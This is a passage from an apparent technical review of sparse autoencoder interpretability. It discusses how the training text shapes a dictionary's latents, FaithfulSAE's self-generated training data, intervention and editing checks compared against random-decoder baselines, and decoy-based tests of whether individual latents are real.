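A network's activations depend on both its weights and the text it processes, so an SAE's latents reflect the two together. Some latents are more informative about the text than about the weights. For example, Bricken and colleagues used the latents for the abbreviation "pone" to work out that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is part of a citation to a PLOS journal.

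Dorrell tested for latents that fire only when another one does, keeping the network and the dictionary the same and changing the text. The GPT-2 SAE passed on English Wikipedia, as it had on its training text. On other text, violations became more common the less the text resembled the training text. One latent fires on islands and beaches in web text, but in code it fires inside nested indentation, and only when a latent for stray spaces is also firing.

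Dorrell's other condition limits the patterns that an optimal dictionary can leave in its reconstruction error. The SAE again failed the condition most clearly on code, because of latents that respond to blank space in code but to formatting or single bytes in web text.

The weights were the same throughout, so the worse fit must come from the text. A dictionary suits the kind of text it was trained on, as a map's legend suits the area it was made for. A map of England might have a symbol for vineyards, which are rare there. On a map of Burgundy the same symbol could fill whole sheets and distinguish very little, much as GPT-2's latent for foreign words fires almost everywhere in a French article. Dorrell suggests using the conditions as a low-compute warning that a dictionary doesn't suit a text. Meeting them is weaker evidence that it does, because the conditions are necessary for an optimal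 dictionary but not sufficient.

To reduce the dependence on a chosen text, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs on text that each model generated from only the marker that opens a document. For Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions that is unlike Pythia's training data. The researchers also counted "fake features", latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences, and found fewer in SAEs trained on the model's own text for five of seven models.

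Most models' SAEs agreed slightly less when trained on text the model had written than on ordinary web text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared fraction was 9.1% on its own text and 10.7% on the Pile. The choice of text affects the result, but a network's own writing is only another sample, and it may omit things the network can recognize but rarely produces.

### Changing a latent and watching the output

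A ship could sail to Sandy Island to check whether it existed. The nearest equivalent for an SAE is to change a latent's activation and see what the network does. SAE training never uses the network's output, so Bricken and colleagues argue that if a latent has sensible effects on that output, the effects must come from the network. When they switched off a latent for DNA sequences, the network got worse at predicting the rest of the sequence. When they fixed a latent at a high value, the network wrote text that matched the latent's interpretation. They also gave Claude descriptions of latents and asked which tokens each one made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

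This check would easily identify a random network, because its predictions are poor however its latents are changed. It is less reliable for single latents in a trained network. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on models of artificial languages and found latents that tracked a property of the input without always affecting the computation. The opposite error is also possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce a behavior, so switching one off may change nothing even though the network normally uses it.

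A successful intervention also doesn't show that a latent has the right boundaries. Suppose the network in the earlier two-neuron example represents "blue" and "square" separately, and a blue square gives the vector (4, 3). Switching off latent A removes the 4 units of "blue". Switching off the composed latent C removes the same 4 units along with the 3 units of "square". Both edits stop the network from treating the square as blue, so we can tell them apart only by also checking what happens to "square".

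Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such side effects by copying the values of some latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. They used a trained network and made parts of the SAE random, the reverse of what Heap and colleagues did. In one variant, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B, with JumpReLU SAEs for the variance and BatchTopK SAEs for the editing score.

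| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The SAEs in the second row were far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with a random vector still allows a direction made of 0.8 times that vector plus 0.6 times any direction that training prefers. Such a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the preferred one, whereas unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The result is therefore better evidence that the test tolerates inaccurate directions than that random ones are good enough. The fully random decoders did clearly worse but still reached about four-fifths of the trained score, so a good editing score alone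 is weak evidence that the latents are the network's own features.

Some tasks separate learned dictionaries from random ones more clearly than other tasks do. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a learned dictionary of 131,072 latents with a random one of the same width and about the same average number of active latents. The learned dictionary was much better at matching items from the formal mathematics libraries Metamath and HOL Light. The control was imperfect because 11% of the random latents never fired on the sample used to set it up, but the gap was large. Looking up a theorem probably requires more precise latents than distinguishing broad topics.

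A statistical test can also replace judgment about whether a single latent is real. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) took the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M and made a decoy for each one. The decoys' activity had the same correlations as that of the real latents but carried no extra information about the label, which was whether a sentence from a film review was positive. A classifier trained on latents and decoys together gave 129 latents much more weight than their decoys, while at most 11 decoys outweighed their latents by as much. An estimated share of no more than about 10% of the 129 are therefore false discoveries.

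But "real" here means useful for predicting sentiment. A latent for cooking could fail the test even if the network uses it for recipes, and a latent for the token "terrible" would probably pass even in a random network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a network with random weights. Running Enkhbayar's test on a Pythia with random weights would show how many of the 129 latents depend on anything the network learned.
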